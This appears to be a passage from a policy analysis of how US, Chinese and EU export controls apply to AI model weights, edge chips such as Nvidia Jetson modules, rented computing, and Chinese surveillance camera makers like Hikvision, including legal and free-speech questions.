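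### The June 2026 directive

A government has far more power over a model that stays on its developer's servers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

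The government was concerned about hacking, not surveillance. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks after the first letter, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards.

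The letter's legal basis was doubtful. It relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies and partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. It also noted that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

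Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, recent regulations suggest that letting someone use a hosted model isn't a release. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

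The letter worked immediately, whatever its legal merits, because Anthropic controlled the servers. If Anthropic had published the weights a month earlier, the same letter could have stopped it from hosting the models or releasing new versions, but people with copies could have kept using them. To stop them, the government would have had to find each copy and a law that allowed it to order the holder to delete it.

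A US order could cut off a foreign police force's access to a VLM hosted by an American company, but it could not disable a copy of Gemma 4 already installed on a camera.

### Weights from China

Many of the models suitable for cameras are Chinese, so China's export rules may matter more here than American ones. In July 2026 Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Draft thresholds for weights followed in October. A limit on training computation would have to be below about 10²⁴ operations to cover the 4-billion-parameter model in the example above, roughly a hundredth of the abandoned American figure.

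Even a limit that low would affect only future releases. Qwen3-VL is already on computers around the world under a licence that Alibaba can't revoke. A camera maker in Texas could keep using it, or switch to Gemma 4.

Uren also thought in July that the Trump administration was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the US Entity List, to protect American investment in frontier models. The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company. Listing Alibaba would make it harder for the company to buy American chips, but wouldn't on its own stop an American camera maker from downloading Qwen.

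### How a camera's chip measures up

Chips are easier to control than weights because a factory has to make each one and somebody has to ship it. BIS decides which chips need a licence largely by their "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Datasheets usually count each step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The calculation uses the speed for "dense" data. Manufacturers often advertise a "sparse" speed that is twice as high, because the chip can skip some of the zeros.

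The Jetson T5000, Nvidia's most powerful edge module, is a demanding test. Its headline speed is 2,070 trillion operations per second, but that is for sparse 4-bit data. The dense figures are 1,035 at 4 bits and 517 at 8 bits:

1,035 × 4 = 4,140

517 × 8 = 4,136.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the T5000 falls about 14% short. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the threshold drops to 1,600 if the chip also has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. The T5000 would exceed that density if its chip were smaller than about 699 square millimetres, but this test doesn't apply because Nvidia sells the T5000 for humanoid robots and other physical machines, not for data centres.

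Smaller boards are much further from the limit. Connect Tech, which builds computers around Jetson modules, lists the boards' advertised speeds. Some of these speeds are probably for sparse data, so the table gives each Orin board's highest possible TPP.

| Module | Advertised speed used | TPP | Share of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson T5000 | 1,035 trillion, dense 4-bit | 4,140 | 86% |
| Jetson T4000 | 1,200 trillion, sparse 4-bit, halved | 2,400 | 50% |
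| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 275 trillion, 8-bit | at most 2,200 | at most 46% |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 67 trillion, 8-bit | at most 536 | at most 11% |

The entry-level Orin Nano can already run a 4-billion-parameter VLM. The T5000 has 128 GB of memory, enough for a 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters. That is the largest model size that Qualcomm's surveillance server runs on one card. An export threshold low enough to cover the Orin Nano would also cover many ordinary computers and games consoles, as well as the farm robots and delivery drones that use the same boards.

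In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its treatment of some chips far above the threshold. It began reviewing licences for China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, subject to conditions that include a limit on memory speed. The rule names Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip with nearly four times the T5000's TPP.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

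Chinese companies could avoid chip controls by renting computers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to prevent this. It covers customers that are based, or whose parent company is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The rule regulates the chips, whereas the letter to Anthropic treats remote access as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides such customers with more than 12 million TPP in total. A data centre also needs a licence if it later starts to provide these customers with more than that limit. Sites that share their work over a network count as one data centre.

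The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose parent company is, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. The rule on remote access exempts recommendation systems used by shops and social networks, but not surveillance systems.

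The rule would affect a company such as Hikvision if it rented a large foreign data centre to train its next model, but the company could still train a small model. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a data centre could let Chinese customers use about 750 of them without reaching the limit. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit calculations, those chips could train the 4-billion-parameter model described above in about five weeks.

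The finished model needs no data centre. A police camera that runs it locally uses no rented computing power, so the rule doesn't apply, and neither the camera's chip nor the model needs a licence.

### Hikvision, Dahua and the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed organisation an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, even if other customers can buy the item freely. Cremean (2026) explains how US export law applies abroad through such lists and the "foreign direct product" rule, which covers some goods made in other countries with American technology.

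In October 2019 BIS listed Hikvision, its rival Dahua and six other Chinese technology companies, along with 20 police bodies in Xinjiang. It accused them of involvement in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, including mass detention and high-tech surveillance. BIS added the face-recognition company CloudWalk in 2020, the camera maker Tiandy in 2022, five Hikvision subsidiaries in 2023 and another camera maker, Uniview, in 2024.

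Nvidia needs a licence to sell Hikvision even an Orin Nano, which is far below the chip threshold, and for most items BIS refuses such licences by default. The Entity List is therefore the only US control described here that clearly covers the hardware in an ordinary street camera.

US export rules don't cover published weights, so Hikvision can download Gemma 4 from the same page as everyone else. Google would need a licence only if it sent Hikvision something unpublished, such as confidential technical help with fitting the model into a camera.

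The listing also doesn't prohibit anyone from buying Hikvision's products. Separate US rules restrict federal purchases and the approval of new Hikvision equipment for sale in the United States, but a city in Asia or Africa can freely buy its recorders.

A listed company may try to buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any business at least half owned by listed companies. The Wire China (2025) put the number of additional companies at more than 20,000. BIS suspended the rule less than two months later during trade talks with China and set 10 November 2026 as its new starting date. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) forecast that it would take effect then unless the talks produced another delay.

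Ownership matters less if the parties are independent. The distributors that bid for Chinese police contracts with Hikvision's products could buy American parts in their own names without being Hikvision affiliates. A supplier that knew the parts were going to Hikvision would still need a licence, but it might not know.

### Rules for surveillance products

A government can require a licence for a type of product instead of naming buyers. US crime-control rules require one to export police equipment, such as restraints and fingerprint analysers, to most countries that aren't close US allies. These rules don't cover ordinary video cameras. Since 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security has also considered human rights when reviewing licence applications for most other controlled goods, but this review applies only if the product needs a licence.

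In July 2024 BIS proposed controls on some face-recognition systems designed for mass surveillance. Miller & Chevalier's review of rule changes between January 2025 and June 2026 doesn't mention their adoption. The proposed controls might not have covered the street camera anyway, since its VLM describes clothes and placards and doesn't identify faces.

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 has a broader category, cyber-surveillance items. It defines these as items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Some of them, such as tools for intercepting phone calls, are listed and always need a licence to leave the EU.

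Under Article 5 of the regulation, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted product if its national authority tells it that the product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such an intention through its own checks has to inform the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Unlike the American chip threshold, this rule depends on what the buyer plans to do.

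The definition fits cameras badly. A street camera isn't covert, and it films the street rather than collecting data from somebody's computer or phone. The European Commission's guidelines of October 2024 therefore exclude video cameras that film people in public places. Under the guidelines, face- and emotion-recognition technology that can analyse stored video could qualify, but only if it is specially designed for covert surveillance.

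A recorder with typed search falls between the two. It analyses stored video, and the people in the footage don't know that an officer has searched for them. But it also finds lost children and forklift accidents, so its maker could argue that the product wasn't designed for covert surveillance. A European company selling one to a police force known for arresting protesters would be wise to consult its national authority before shipping.

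| Object of control | Does it reach the street camera? |
|---|---|
| Published weights | No US licence needed |
| Edge chip | Below the US threshold |
| Rented computing | Relevant to training large models, not to running the camera |
| Finished camera | Not on the US crime-control list; generally outside the EU definition |
| Listed buyer | Yes, for American parts and other items under US export rules |

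### What the controls have achieved

Hikvision's annual revenue has grown about 60% since BIS listed the company, from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024. The listing may still have slowed its growth, and the total includes products unrelated to surveillance. But the controls didn't stop Hikvision from developing new products, since it launched the AcuSeek recorder nearly six years after the listing.

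Before 2019, Hikvision advertised cameras and recorders with AI chips from Intel and Nvidia, and it must have changed some parts since then. To build its current models into cameras, it needed stocks of such chips, licensed supplies or substitutes. Chinese companies now design their own AI processors, and a camera doesn't need the most advanced kind.

A listed company doesn't always lose its American suppliers. Documents that Congress released in 2021 show that over about six months BIS approved 69% of applications to supply Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and more than 90% of those to supply the chipmaker SMIC. The approved licences were worth about $61 billion for Huawei and $42 billion for SMIC. Both companies were under particular licensing policies, and no similar public figures are known for Hikvision, but these figures show that the effect of a listing depends heavily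 on which licences BIS then approves.

Penalties fall mostly on the seller. Miller & Chevalier describe three recent cases:

| Company | What it supplied | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems (2025) | Chip-design tools that reached a listed Chinese military university through an alias | $140 million, with a guilty plea |
| Applied Materials (February 2026) | Chipmaking equipment for a listed customer, assembled in South Korea | About $252 million |
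| Robert Bosch (June 2026) | German-made sensors and automotive software for Huawei | About $36 million |

Applied Materials moved assembly to South Korea to avoid losing business when BIS listed its customer, and it wrongly believed this took the machines outside US rules. The Bosch case went further, since the goods came from Germany and fell under US rules only because the factories that made them used American-derived equipment. BIS can therefore reach a foreign parts supplier that has something to lose in the United States. None of these cases involved surveillance cameras.

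A breach of export rules is also easier to prove than a breach of a model's licence, because investigators can look for invoices, shipping records and emails about the customer's identity. They don't need to see what an officer typed into the camera. BIS received $44 million more for enforcement and the protection of sensitive technology in the 2026 financial year. It has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

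Once goods arrive, the seller and BIS depend largely on what the buyer tells them. The January 2026 rule lets China buy some advanced chips if the seller identifies the downstream users and restricts resale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these conditions as very hard to verify, because buyers can redirect chips after import and hide behind shell companies. Chip location checks might help with data-centre hardware, but nobody has designed them for a cheap camera board.

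### Where a control can still bite

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods.

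A chokepoint is a step that few suppliers can perform and that users can't easily avoid. Training a frontier model is one, because it takes thousands of advanced chips from a handful of manufacturers. The step before publication is another, because only the developer has the weights then. Neither chokepoint helps much with models small enough to run on a camera, because a modest data centre can train one and capable ones are already public.

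Export rules can still restrict the sale of parts and finished products. Putting a police supplier on a list of restricted buyers can cut it off from particular components or raise their price, and can make respectable foreign companies reluctant to deal with it. Listing works best when the supplier has few alternatives. Chinese buyers still have few alternatives to American data-centre chips, but they have many more for camera chips.

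### Speech and competition

A US restriction on publishing weights would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", where someone needs official permission before publishing. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licences for encryption software on this ground. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that source code was protected expression, but the court withdrew the decision to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before a final ruling.

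Weights are a harder case than source code because people can't read them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though they still treat limits on open release as a form of prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections.

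Henderson and Lemley's doubts about copyright also matter here. If nobody wrote the weights, a developer can't easily claim them as its own creative work or speech. A ruling along those lines would weaken the developer's licence and strengthen the government's power to control publication. Controls on chips and cameras avoid most of this argument because shipping hardware isn't normally speech.

One objection to export rules is that a country that restricts its own models loses the market to foreign competitors. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence the day after the Anthropic directive and advertised it as a model that any business could run on its own hardware. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. The timing shows how quickly alternatives appear, but companies prepare such releases well in advance,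 so the directive probably didn't cause them.

An essay in Just Security argues that controls on open models would be easy to get around and would harm innovation and American influence. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes a tension in US policy between spreading open models to gain influence and restricting the most advanced closed ones.

This objection is strong for cameras, because a foreign police force that lost access to Gemma could install Qwen the same day. It is weaker against a refusal to sell to a particular police supplier. The United States would lose some sales, but most camera makers and all the farms and warehouses could keep buying.

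### Use at home

Export rules generally apply only when something leaves a country, changes hands abroad or reaches a foreign person. They don't govern how a country's own police use equipment they already have. Chinese police can use a Chinese recorder with a Chinese model without exporting anything, and American police can run Gemma 4 on an American computer to list the people at a protest in their own city.

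The supplier's nationality can matter before the camera is installed. If Chinese police wanted American chips for their recorder, BIS might have to approve the sale. But if the parts and the model are both domestic, the police don't need any foreign government's approval, and the protesters have to rely on their own country's laws.
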